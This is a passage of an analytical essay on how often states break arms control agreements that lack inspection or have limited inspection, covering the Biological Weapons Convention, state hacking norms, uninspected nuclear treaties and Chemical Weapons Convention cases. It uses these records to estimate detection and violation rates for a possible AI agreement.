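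The history of arms control contains both patterns. States distrusted each other's nuclear programmes and demanded inspectors, as in the middle column. Biological weapons are also tempting enough to cause concern, but they have no inspectors, as in the right-hand column. The direction of the bias is therefore uncertain, but a forecaster can often find out why a particular agreement has no inspectors. If an AI agreement limited only what governments could already see from outside, the naval treaties and the 1963 test ban would be reasonable comparisons. If governments had asked for inspections but accepted an AI agreement without them, the violation rate would probably be closer to that of the hard-to-check promises.

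## The Biological Weapons Convention, a ban without inspectors

The BWC is the best-known of the treaties that are hard to verify. Its first article forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, or any weapon designed to deliver them. Whether an activity is legal therefore depends on its purpose. A plant that legally grows bacteria for vaccines would become illegal if its owners meant to fill bombs with them. The second article required members to destroy any weapons they already had or convert them to peaceful use.

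### Reports, meetings and complaints

Since 1987, members have exchanged annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, in place of inspections. The reports cover high-security laboratories, biodefence work, unusual outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. More than 110 of the 186 members filed one in 2024, according to the U.S. State Department (2025), or about 60 per cent. The commitment to file is political, not legally binding, and nobody verifies the contents.

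Whether a country files reports is poor evidence of whether it complies with the treaty. China has filed one every year since 1989, but the U.S. State Department believes that two Chinese sites made biological weapons before 1972, and China's reports have never mentioned them. North Korea filed once, in 1990, to declare that it had nothing to report. Many countries that nobody suspects do not file at all, often because they have few officials to do the work.

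A member that suspects another of a violation can call a formal meeting of all the parties, as Cuba did in 1997 and Russia in 2022. It can also ask the UN Security Council to investigate, which only Russia has done, also in 2022. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself, and these five are among the countries most able to run a large programme.

### Why there is still no inspectorate

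Early drafts of the treaty included limited provisions for handling suspected violations, but the negotiators dropped them. The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors during the Cold War. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and doubted that the ban could be verified or needed to be. Sweden tried to reopen the issue in 1980 but failed.

The end of the Cold War allowed the parties to reconsider verification. In 1991 they set up a group of government experts, VEREX, which studied 21 possible measures, including inspections and the monitoring of scientific publications. It concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could increase confidence. From 1995 to 2001 another group negotiated a legally binding protocol over 24 sessions. The chairman's 210-page final draft would have created an organisation whose inspectors regularly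 visited declared sites and could investigate suspicious ones.

In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft protocol and the approach behind it. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch violators, who could pass off weapons work as medical research or do it at undeclared sites. They also argued that visits would expose biodefence and commercial secrets. Critics such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson replied that the decision undermined efforts against proliferation and contradicted Washington's warnings about germ weapons in hostile countries.

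Countries other than the United States also held up the protocol. Iran and other importing countries wanted fewer restrictions on trade in biological equipment, but exporting countries refused to give them up. Russia wanted the protocol to define forbidden agents and quantities, while Western governments feared that such a list would seem to permit anything left off it. The American objection was still decisive, and it closely fits the trade-off between detection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported on three classified American biodefence projects, one of which involved building a model of a germ bomblet. Washington called the projects defensive, but several legal scholars thought they broke the treaty.

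The claim that visits would find nothing is weaker. In January 1991, more than a year before Moscow admitted anything, American and British experts toured four Soviet institutes. Their hosts had cleaned up and denied everything, but the visitors left convinced that they had seen parts of an offensive programme. However, a defector had told them where to look, and ordinary inspectors could not count on that kind of help.

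After 2001 the parties did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the treaty. The United Nations (2026) summarises the group's mandate as including "possible legally-binding measures". SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* reports that procedural deadlock kept the group from adopting a final report at the end of 2025, and that the United States has been recruiting countries for an initiative to monitor the treaty with AI.

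By late August 2026, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of a draft report, according to CBW Events' daily account of the talks, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But no state is bound by any paragraph until all of them agree on the whole text. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned references to legally binding verification, and India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to every member. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists the old dispute over trade restrictions among the deepest remaining disagreements.

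The last session opens on 7 December 2026, and a review conference will consider the results in 2027. A successful session would lead to a scientific advisory body, a mechanism for technical assistance and another working group to discuss verification. Inspectors are therefore very unlikely before the 2030s, whatever the outcome.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. It was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, and it expanded its programme at about the time it signed. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. At its height the whole programme employed up to 65,000 people at several hundred sites.

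Outsiders learned of the Soviet biological weapons programme in stages. In April 1979 anthrax killed between 65 and 100 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. The accident gave Western governments their first strong evidence, but some scientists, including Meselson, found the official Soviet explanation of contaminated meat plausible. The United States first formally found the Soviet Union in violation of the convention in January 1984. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a programme about ten times as large as British and American intelligence had suspected. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, confirmed this account and added to it after he left for the United States in 1992.

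President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher privately took Pasechnik's information to Gorbachev, but Soviet officials kept denying the charge. In April 1992, Russia's first president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it was true. Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk that year and found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

The delay can be counted from 26 March 1975, when the treaty took effect and the existing programme became illegal.

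| Event | Date | Years after March 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk | April 1979 | 4.0 |
| First formal US finding | January 1984 | 8.8 |
| Pasechnik's defection | October 1989 | 14.6 |
| Yeltsin's admission | April 1992 | 17.0 |

A dataset of accusations would have recorded the violation after about nine years, and a dataset of confirmed violations after 17. One confirmation in 17 years suggests that a violation has about a 6 per cent chance of being confirmed each year. This is a crude estimate from a single case, but a much higher figure is hard to defend, because at 20 per cent a year a programme would have had only a 2 per cent chance of remaining unconfirmed for 17 years. At 6 per cent a year, slightly more than half of such programmes would still be unconfirmed after a decade.

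Even this may be optimistic for other countries. The Soviet programme was enormous, it had a fatal accident near a large city, and a senior manager defected to the West. Then the state that ran it collapsed. A programme with a few dozen scientists in one building would produce far fewer clues.

After Russia's admission, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in September 1992 on mutual visits to establish what had happened and whether it had stopped. The visits ended within a few years, with Russia's main military laboratories still closed to outsiders. David Kelly, a British expert who took part, thought the arrangement had produced good evidence of violations from 1975 to 1991 but not a full account of the programme or of what Russia continued.

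### Project Coast

South Africa joined the treaty in 1975 and started a secret chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, in 1981. Wouter Basson, an army doctor, headed it. The programme was far smaller than the Soviet one, with perhaps a few hundred staff, mostly in front companies that the military controlled. Much of the biological work was aimed at killing individual opponents of apartheid, so it needed no large factories or test ranges that a satellite might have seen.

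American and British diplomats confronted the South African government about the programme in 1994, 13 years after it began. The public learned the details later and largely by luck. In 1997 police arrested Basson on drug charges, and the case led investigators to trunks full of project documents. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated crimes of the apartheid era, held hearings on the programme in 1998. A court acquitted Basson of all charges in 2002, but the documents and testimony leave little doubt that the programme existed and that its purpose was not peaceful.

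Public confirmation again took 17 years. It is a coincidence that the two delays were equal, but both confirmations followed a change of regime. No such change has opened the archives of China, North Korea or Iran, and Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. The chance of discovery in those countries could therefore be well below 6 per cent a year.

### Accusations that nobody could settle

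In its latest findings, from April 2025, the U.S. State Department assessed that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes and are violating the treaty. It concluded that the Soviet programme was "absorbed, not dismantled", citing closed military sites and renovation work at a former weapons laboratory. Its assessment of North Korea relied mainly on undisclosed intelligence and the country's technical capability. It expressed only "concerns" about China and Iran, and acknowledged that Iran's legal medical research was hard to distinguish from forbidden work. The charge against Russia is the most credible, because the Soviet programme certainly existed and Russia has never shown that all of it ended. Outsiders have much less evidence about the other countries.

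American findings have also changed while the conduct stayed the same. The Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report* criticized the State Department for still calling it "unclear" in 2012 whether Russia had met its obligations. The 2025 finding means that Russia had been in violation all along. Yet in 2005 the department had named China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria as having or seeking biological arms, according to the Arms Control Association. Cuba is absent from the 2025 findings. Syria has signed the treaty but never ratified it, so it should not be counted as a party.

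One American accusation was probably wrong. In 1981 the Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union and its allies had used toxins, known as "yellow rain", against villagers and guerrillas in South-East Asia. Within the region, it mainly accused Laos and Vietnam, both members of the treaty. Meselson and other scientists found that samples of the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen and matched the droppings of wild bees. Other laboratories could not reproduce the early toxin results. Washington never withdrew the charge, but most independent experts now doubt it.

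The United States has faced accusations too. At the 1997 meeting, Cuba accused it of spraying crop-eating insects from a plane. Of the twelve states that sent in written assessments, nine found that the evidence did not support the charge, while China and Vietnam considered the evidence inconclusive. In 2022, Russia alleged that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were doing military biological work. States did not agree on a conclusion at the formal meeting Russia requested. When Russia asked the Security Council for an investigation, only China voted with it, while three members voted against and ten abstained.

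Russia renewed the charge in June 2026. According to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026), the Russian defence ministry argued that newly declassified American documents showed officials had concealed information about the laboratories, some of which studied dangerous pathogens. Neither point would establish a violation. The treaty permits public health laboratories to study dangerous pathogens, and those in many countries do. Concealment would be a reason to investigate, but not evidence of a weapon.

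Two other events in 2026 show how little outsiders can do to resolve a suspicion. In February, five European governments blamed Russia for the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny after tests found a rare toxin in samples from his body. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio saw no reason to dispute their conclusion, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. Moscow denies responsibility. If the accusation is true, Russia broke both the BWC and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In October, an employee of a plague laboratory in Siberia died. CNA's *Russia denies imposing anti-plague measures after death of worker* (2026) reported that the regional governor blamed pneumonia, citing a Russian health inspection, and that Rubio urged Moscow to release more information. Nobody has alleged a treaty violation over this death, and it does not belong in a count of violations. But Rubio could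 only ask for information, as Western governments had after Sverdlovsk.

### The count

In the table below, "admitted" means the government confessed to the programme, "documented" means public records and testimony establish that it existed, and "alleged" means another government made the accusation. The years are approximate and cover only the time the country was a party to the treaty.

| State | Conduct | Status | Party-years |
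|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and Russia, 1975–92 | Offensive programme | Admitted | 17 |
| South Africa, 1981–93 | Project Coast | Documented | 12 |
| Russia since 1992 | Continued programme | Alleged | 35 |
| North Korea since 1987 | Offensive programme | Alleged | 40 |
| China since 1984 | Old programme, toxin research | Alleged, as a concern | 42 |
| Iran since 1993 | Research with military uses | Alleged, as a concern | 34 |
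| Laos and Vietnam to 1983 | Use of toxins | Alleged, widely doubted | 11 |
| Cuba, 2002–03 | Weapons research | Alleged | 2 |
| United States, 1996 and since 2022 | Crop pests, laboratories in Ukraine | Alleged, widely doubted | 6 |
| Ukraine since 2022 | Laboratories | Alleged, widely doubted | 5 |

The table leaves out Iraq, which ratified the treaty only in 1991, after it had done most of its weapons work. UN inspectors uncovered its programme. Including Iraq would add one state to each of the totals below.

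The denominator for the compliance rates is party-years. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives 189 parties as of December 2025, while SIPRI gives 190. Membership grew from a few dozen states in 1975 to about 140 in the late 1990s, which adds up to roughly 7,000 party-years to date. An error of a few hundred party-years would hardly affect the rates.

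| | Admitted and documented | Plus US findings of violation | Plus all other allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Share of 189 parties | 1.1% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| Party-years in violation | 29 | 104 | 204 |
| Share of 7,000 party-years | 0.4% | 1.5% | 2.9% |

The upper figure is about five times the lower one per party and seven times per party-year. The gap is wider per party-year because most of the American allegations concern programmes that supposedly lasted for decades. Russia alone accounts for 35 of the extra party-years but adds no state to the count.

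Both ends are poor estimates of the true violation rate (*v*). Using the lower figure means assuming that every hidden programme has come to light, and using the upper one means assuming that every accusation is correct. The middle column is a better starting point, but it depends on one government's intelligence and would still miss any programme that nobody suspects.

All of these rates average over members that mostly had no programme and didn't want one. The record is much worse among states that had something to give up. The United States and the Soviet Union both had large programmes in the late 1960s, and the United States dismantled its weapons while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own. Because the Soviet programme began before the treaty, South Africa is the only admitted or documented case of a member starting a programme after it joined, which is one new violation in 7,000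 party-years. Using that rate to forecast compliance with an AI agreement would assume that its members had no forbidden activity under way when they signed.

### The same decade seen from 1985, 1995 and 2026

Most of the evidence about violations from 1975 to 1984 has had time to surface. About 100 states had joined the convention by the end of that period, accumulating roughly 750 party-years. A researcher's count of violations in that decade would have depended on when it was made.

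| Conduct in 1975–84, as known in | 1985 | 1995 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted or documented violators | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Share of about 100 parties | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Party-years in violation | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Share of about 750 party-years | 0% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Violators if allegations count | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In 1985 the public record contained no confirmed violations, although the Soviet biological weapons programme, the largest in history, had been illegal for a decade. By 1995 Yeltsin's admission had added the Soviet Union. South Africa was still missing because the public did not yet know about Project Coast. The last row grew more slowly. It listed the Soviet Union, Laos and Vietnam in 1985, then added China, which had joined the convention in the last weeks of 1984, and later South Africa.

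The 1985 allegations also give a rough measure of the accusers' accuracy. The accusers had identified one of the two violators now known, so their detection probability (*d*) over the decade was 0.5. If the charges against Laos and Vietnam were false, they had also accused two of about 98 compliant parties, so their false-accusation rate (*f*) was about 0.02. These figures rest on three accusations, and *d* would be lower if other programmes from those years are still secret.

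The record for recent years is probably about as incomplete now as the record for 1975–84 was in 1985. No admitted or documented programme in the count began after 1981. With the same 17-year delay, a programme that began in 2010 would become known in 2027.

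## State hacking norms and other promises nobody inspects

In 2015 governments made two promises about hacking that have no inspectors and, unlike the BWC, no legal force. That summer, UN experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave online. In September, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged that their governments would not hack companies to help their own firms compete.

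### What the two promises forbid

*President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (The White House, 2015) records the US–China pledge that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The two sides also agreed on a hotline and a twice-yearly dialogue to review how well each answered the other's requests for help with hacking cases, but neither gained the right to inspect the other's computers.

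The pledge does not cover ordinary spying on governments and armies, so to prove a violation, an accuser must show why the hackers stole something, ideally by tracing the stolen file to a competitor. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security firm FireEye, describes frequent thefts of data, such as navigation technology, that could serve either an army or a company. FireEye could not tell which purpose a theft served without knowing how the thieves used the data. The word "knowingly" in the pledge creates another gap, and CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) suggests that it may have encouraged China to keep enough distance from its hackers to deny involvement.

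The UN norm on critical infrastructure, which the United States had pushed for (Council on Foreign Relations, *The 2015 GGE Report*), has similar gaps. It says states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its service to the public, where doing so is contrary to their obligations under international law (United Nations, 2015). So the norm adds little to existing law, and hackers who break into a power company and merely wait may not breach it. A second expert report, from 2021, lets each state decide which of its own infrastructure is critical (United Nations).

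No institution rules on breaches of either promise. UN members agreed in July 2025 to set up a permanent forum on ICT security, according to UNIDIR's *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (2026). It held its organisational session in March 2026, but Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* describes the forum's task as continuing discussions about the norms. Terminology can also hide breaches. The U.S. State Department's arms control reports generally use "violation" only for legal obligations and "adherence" for political commitments. A dataset that followed this rule would record no violations of either hacking promise, even if states broke both.

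### Break-ins before and after the pledge

FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. Between early 2013 and June 2016 it identified 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them at American organisations. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives three monthly figures from the data:

| Month | Break-ins |
|---|---|
| April 2014 | More than 70 |
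| July 2015, two months before the pledge | 40 |
| May 2016, eight months after the pledge | Fewer than 5 |

The number of break-ins started to fall more than a year before the pledge. If it had kept falling at the same pace, it would have reached 20 to 28 by May 2016, depending on whether one extends the decline in absolute or percentage terms. The actual figure was much lower, so something else probably happened around the time of the pledge. Late discovery may explain part of the difference, because victims can take months to notice a break-in. But to explain all of it, more than three-quarters of the break-ins in May 2016 would have to be missing from the count.

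FireEye attributed the decline to several causes. Xi was reorganising the army and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. Security firms had exposed Chinese hacking in detail, and the United States indicted five Chinese army officers in May 2014, just before the decline began. Shortly before Xi's visit in September 2015, the press reported that Washington was preparing sanctions. In the deterrence condition, indictments and sanctions raise the loss *L* from being caught, so hacking could have fallen even if monitoring had not improved. Lawfare also published an argument that American accusations helped Xi to centralise power.

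The hackers may also have become harder to detect or chosen other victims. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* mentions both possibilities and cites Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, which reported that Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation companies had nearly tripled in early 2016. Christopher Porter, a FireEye strategist, thinks hacking on the old scale almost certainly could not have continued unnoticed. In *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control* (2017), he points out that FireEye's customers included over half of the 500 largest American companies. He concedes that the hackers might have moved to foreign subsidiaries or to firms without outside security help. The decline was probably real, but nobody can say how much of it the pledge caused.

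The hacking did not stop either. In the nine months after the pledge, FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that private security executives thought China was keeping the pledge, while US officials were not ready to say so.

By 2018 opinions had diverged further. CNAS found little evidence of blatant breaches, and The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work* (2018) read a US counterintelligence report as implying that the pledge had worked. But that November, Attorney General Jeff Sessions said China had obviously not kept its commitment. The Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) quotes him and cites security firms that had seen Chinese hacking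 increase again. The office had just imposed tariffs partly because of this hacking, so it had a motive to find the problem getting worse.

Indictments are better evidence, but charges filed after the pledge can concern hacking done before it. The trade office cited October 2018 charges against Chinese intelligence officers and hackers over attempts to steal jet-engine designs between 2010 and May 2015, before the pledge. In 2017 prosecutors charged three men from a Chinese security company with thefts that included satellite-navigation files, taken a few months after the pledge, but did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering the thefts. The clearest case came in December 2018, when the United States charged two men with a long campaign of commercial theft that had continued into 2018, and tied them to China's Ministry of State Security. China denied it. If the charge is true, China,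 one of the pledge's two parties, broke it within about three years.

### Attacks on infrastructure

The General Assembly endorsed the UN norms on 23 December 2015. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States did not charge Russian military intelligence officers with the attack until 2020.

The main accusation against China concerns Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that entered American communications, transport and utility networks from mid-2021. Microsoft concluded with "medium confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis (Bamber and Shelley, 2026, *Major Cyber Incident*). In October 2026 private researchers described a second network that the group had built from hacked devices, which it replaced rapidly to avoid detection. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers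 uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, reported that the group had used this network to enter hundreds of infrastructure networks, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, reported that the operation had lasted three years.

In August 2026 US authorities seized internet domains that they linked to another Chinese campaign against infrastructure and federal agencies (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*). China's foreign ministry replied that the charge lacked evidence. It also accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of breaking into the centre that keeps China's national time and preparing to disrupt it, according to the Chinese state media article *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026). Chinese officials had first made that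 accusation in October 2025, and the ministry complained that Washington had never responded.

Russia has been accused of actual sabotage. In July 2026 Britain and the European Union blamed its Federal Security Service (FSB) for an attack on Poland's power grid the previous December. The attackers tried to use destructive software but did not cause widespread disruption, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026). The Kremlin denied any part in cyberattacks on Europe, the Russian news site Lenta.ru reported the next day. Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems to sabotage factories* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation into hackers linked to Moscow whose attacks had burst pipes and started fires. In November the Kremlin dismissed speculation that Russia had disabled supermarket freezers across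 Europe, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Denies It’s Behind Freezer Attacks at European Supermarkets* (2026). In 2023 the FSB itself alleged that the NSA had hacked thousands of iPhones in Russia with Apple's help, which Apple denied. The alleged hacking would be spying rather than a breach of the infrastructure norm.

| Target | Suspected state | Breach of the norm if the suspicion is correct? |
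|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Russia | Yes |
| American networks, since 2021 | China | Doubtful, because the hackers have apparently only prepared for damage |
| Chinese time centre, made public in 2025 | United States | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Polish grid, 2025 | Russia | Probably, although the attack largely failed |
| European supermarket freezers, 2026 | Russia | Only if food shops count as critical infrastructure |

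### Attribution in place of inspection

Attribution, working out who was behind a hack, takes the place of verification here. It needs no access to the accused country because much of the evidence is on the victim's computers. Analysts group incidents that share tools, servers or habits, then look for signs of where the hackers work, such as the language settings in their software, their working hours and their choice of targets. FireEye says it never finds a single decisive clue. Hackers can plant false clues, although they usually make mistakes elsewhere.

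Tracing a group to a country does not prove that its government is responsible. FireEye's 72 groups included soldiers and contractors, and perhaps also patriotic amateurs and criminals, with varying degrees of state direction. The purpose of a hack is often even harder to establish. Christopher Porter writes that analysts argue far more about what a break-in was for than about which country sponsored it.

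For the US–China pledge, the detection probability (*d*) is therefore the product of several chances. Suppose victims notice 60 per cent of thefts, analysts trace 70 per cent of those to a government, the victim's government publicises half of the traced cases, and it can show a commercial purpose in 30 per cent of these. Then *d* for a single theft is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 6 per cent. But hackers strike often, and if each theft has the same independent chance of detection, a government that commits 50 a year has a 96 per cent chance of being caught at least once. A government that commits two has a 12 per cent chance. Attribution is therefore likely to expose large campaigns but can easily miss a state that cheats rarely. Biological weapons programmes are harder to catch in this way because they need not leave evidence on foreign computers.

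The value of *d* also depends on who is looking. FireEye admits that its view of a region depends on where its customers are. Western firms publish much more about Chinese and Russian hacking than about American hacking. Porter notes that governments may overlook industrial espionage by a friend but prosecute a rival for it. A count based on Western sources would probably find more Chinese and Russian violations than American ones even if all three countries behaved alike.

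The false-accusation rate (*f*) is probably low for the claim that hackers work from a particular country, but higher for claims about who gave the orders and why. The UN experts wrote in 2015 that accusations should be substantiated and that an attack's origin in a country may not be enough to blame its government. But accusers often keep their best evidence secret to protect their sources, and neither promise created a body that could examine it in confidence. The accused government can deny the charge, so being caught may do it little harm. According to DiMolfetta, Volt Typhoon built its second network after a US crackdown on the first.

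### Promises that have mostly held

Some older promises with little or no routine inspection have much better records. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. Parties may observe one another's activities at sea, but the treaty has no inspectorate, and a small device in deep water would be hard to find. No state is known to have broken the treaty, but states have had little reason to cheat. Submarines can carry the same missiles and move around, and the treaty does not restrict them.

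The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit. Other states can track launches and satellites but cannot easily tell what a satellite carries. For decades this hardly mattered, because missiles on land were cheaper, more accurate and easier to control than bombs in orbit. The Soviet Union did deploy a missile that could fly part of the way around the Earth before dropping its warhead. The United States did not treat this as a violation, since the weapon never completed an orbit and the tests carried no nuclear warheads. States may now have more reason to break the ban, because a nuclear explosion in space could disable many satellites at once. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Russia denied it, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

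The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent. It counts as an inspected agreement because its main parties may send observers to any station at any time, but visits are infrequent and there is no permanent inspectorate. Antarctica has little military value, and a base or a nuclear test there would be hard to hide. Dual-use equipment is harder to judge, because a satellite station can serve an army as well as scientists. Nobody has established a serious military violation.

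The nuclear withdrawals of 1991–92 rested on parallel promises rather than a treaty. In September 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would bring home its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its ships. Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later, and Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. Neither side could inspect the other. But after the failed coup of August 1991, both feared that Moscow would lose control of weapons scattered across a disintegrating country, so leaving them in place was unattractive.

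Other governments could confirm much of the withdrawal because the weapons left their territory. But no outsiders watched Russia destroy the warheads it had promised to eliminate, and American officials later doubted that it had finished. By then Russia's conventional forces had weakened, which gave it more reason to keep some of these warheads. The dispute is therefore about the part of the promise that was both hard to verify and tempting to break.

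| Promise | Was cheating attractive? | Would others see it? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commercial hacking | Yes | Theft often, purpose rarely | Probably broken |
| No damage to infrastructure | Yes, especially in a conflict | Damage yes, preparation less often | Broken |
| No nuclear weapons on the seabed | Hardly | Only large installations | No known violation |
| No nuclear weapons in orbit | Hardly at first, perhaps more now | Launch yes, contents rarely | No known violation, one suspected project |
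| No military use of Antarctica | Hardly | Bases and explosions yes, dual use less clearly | No established serious violation |
| Nuclear withdrawals of 1991–92 | Not at first, more later | Withdrawal largely, destruction no | Withdrawals kept, destruction disputed |

These good records seem to reflect low temptation more than visibility, since a weapon on the seabed or in orbit could be hard to detect. This is partly a selection effect, so pooling these promises with ones that are more tempting to break would make uninspected agreements look safer than they are. The seabed and space treaties have roughly 10,000 party-years without a confirmed violation. Adding them to the BWC's 7,000 party-years would cut the admitted and documented violation rate from 0.4 to under 0.2 per cent without any change in how BWC members behaved.

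## Violations that happened under inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and nuclear safeguards give inspectors far more access than any of those promises do, but states have still cheated on both. In most cases, they cheated where inspectors had no right to go or no reason to look.

### Syria's missing weapons

Syria joined the CWC in October 2013, two months after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had taken them away by June 2014. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty's inspections, normally visits only declared sites. In Syria, the OPCW's members also let inspectors visit any other site that a member linked to the programme.

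OPCW specialists started checking the declaration in 2014 and soon found traces of nerve agents at sites where Syria had declared none. Syria repeatedly amended the declaration without explaining the gaps. The inspectors knew the declaration was incomplete, but they did not know where the missing weapons were, so their wider right of access was of little use.

Inspectors found the weapons only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In May 2026 an OPCW team found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, and extensive documents, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The new authorities have since destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Inspectors took about a year to detect that the declaration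 was false and more than 12 years to find the weapons.

Attacks also continued after 2013, many of them with chlorine. Syria could legally keep chlorine because it has many civilian uses, and visits to declared sites could not have stopped anyone from filling a barrel bomb with it. The world learned of the attacks from victims, doctors and videos. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government for four of them, including a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate that November. OPCW members then empowered the OPCW to identify those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Syria kept the hidden weapons despite these measures and despite missile strikes on Syrian targets by the United States in 2017 and by the United States, Britain and France in 2018.

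### Nerve agents and tear gas

In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of its declared chemical weapons, about 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, somebody used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Novichoks are a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed and Russia had never declared. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling a perfume bottle that contained the poison.

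A British military laboratory identified the poison within days, and OPCW laboratories confirmed the result. In August 2020 Alexei Navalny survived poisoning with a similar agent, which German, French and Swedish laboratories identified before the OPCW did. In both cases inspectors could test samples because the country treating the victims had invited them. They had no routine right to search undeclared Russian laboratories, and a few grams of nerve agent would be very hard to find anyway.

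Russia denies both attacks. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Russian military intelligence had carried out the Salisbury attack and that President Putin had authorised it. Western governments expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats in response in 2018. If Russia also poisoned Navalny two years later, as the evidence suggests, the expulsions did not deter it.

The allegations from Ukraine concern a different kind of breach. The CWC allows police to use tear gas but bars armies from using it as a method of warfare. In September 2026, 19 experts wrote to US Secretary of State Marco Rubio that almost 14,000 incidents of Russian chemical use had been reported since the 2022 invasion. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath 2026) reproduces the letter, which notes that American and European governments also accuse Russia of using chloropicrin, a chemical weapon from the First World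 War. The OPCW has found tear gas in samples from the front, but its mandate there did not include identifying who used it. Russia denies the charge and makes the same one against Ukraine.

A dataset of incidents would come almost entirely from this one war. Counting by party-year reduces the same reports to one state in alleged violation for about four years.

### Late destruction

The Chemical Weapons Convention gave members until April 2007 to destroy their stockpiles, with a possible extension to April 2012. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, both under inspection. Neither country hid its delay. Cost was a major cause in both, as was local opposition to incinerators in the United States. Other members asked for regular progress reports but imposed no penalty.

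In its report on 2022, the U.S. State Department acknowledged that the country had not yet destroyed the last 1.3 per cent of its stockpile, ten years after the final deadline, but still judged the United States to be in compliance with all its arms control obligations. Destroying stockpiles is central to the treaty, so this was a substantive lapse. But it was a failure of capacity of the kind Chayes and Chayes describe, and counting it together with secret stocks would tell a forecaster little about cheating. The main count below therefore excludes it. Including the two countries would add 16 party-years.

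### The inspection nobody requests

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), any member may demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, including undeclared sites, and the accused state may not refuse. The Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. No state has ever demanded one, even after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury.

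One reason states don't request inspections is that the accused state can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site, long enough to move a small stock or clean a laboratory. Suppose an accuser is 80 per cent sure that a site is in breach, and the delay means that inspectors would find a real breach only half the time. The chance that they find nothing is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 per cent. If they found nothing, the site would still be more likely than not to have been in breach (0.4 / 0.6, or 67 per cent), but the accused government would announce that inspectors had cleared it. The accuser would also have revealed what its intelligence services knew. So the lack of requests is not evidence that states have no suspicions.

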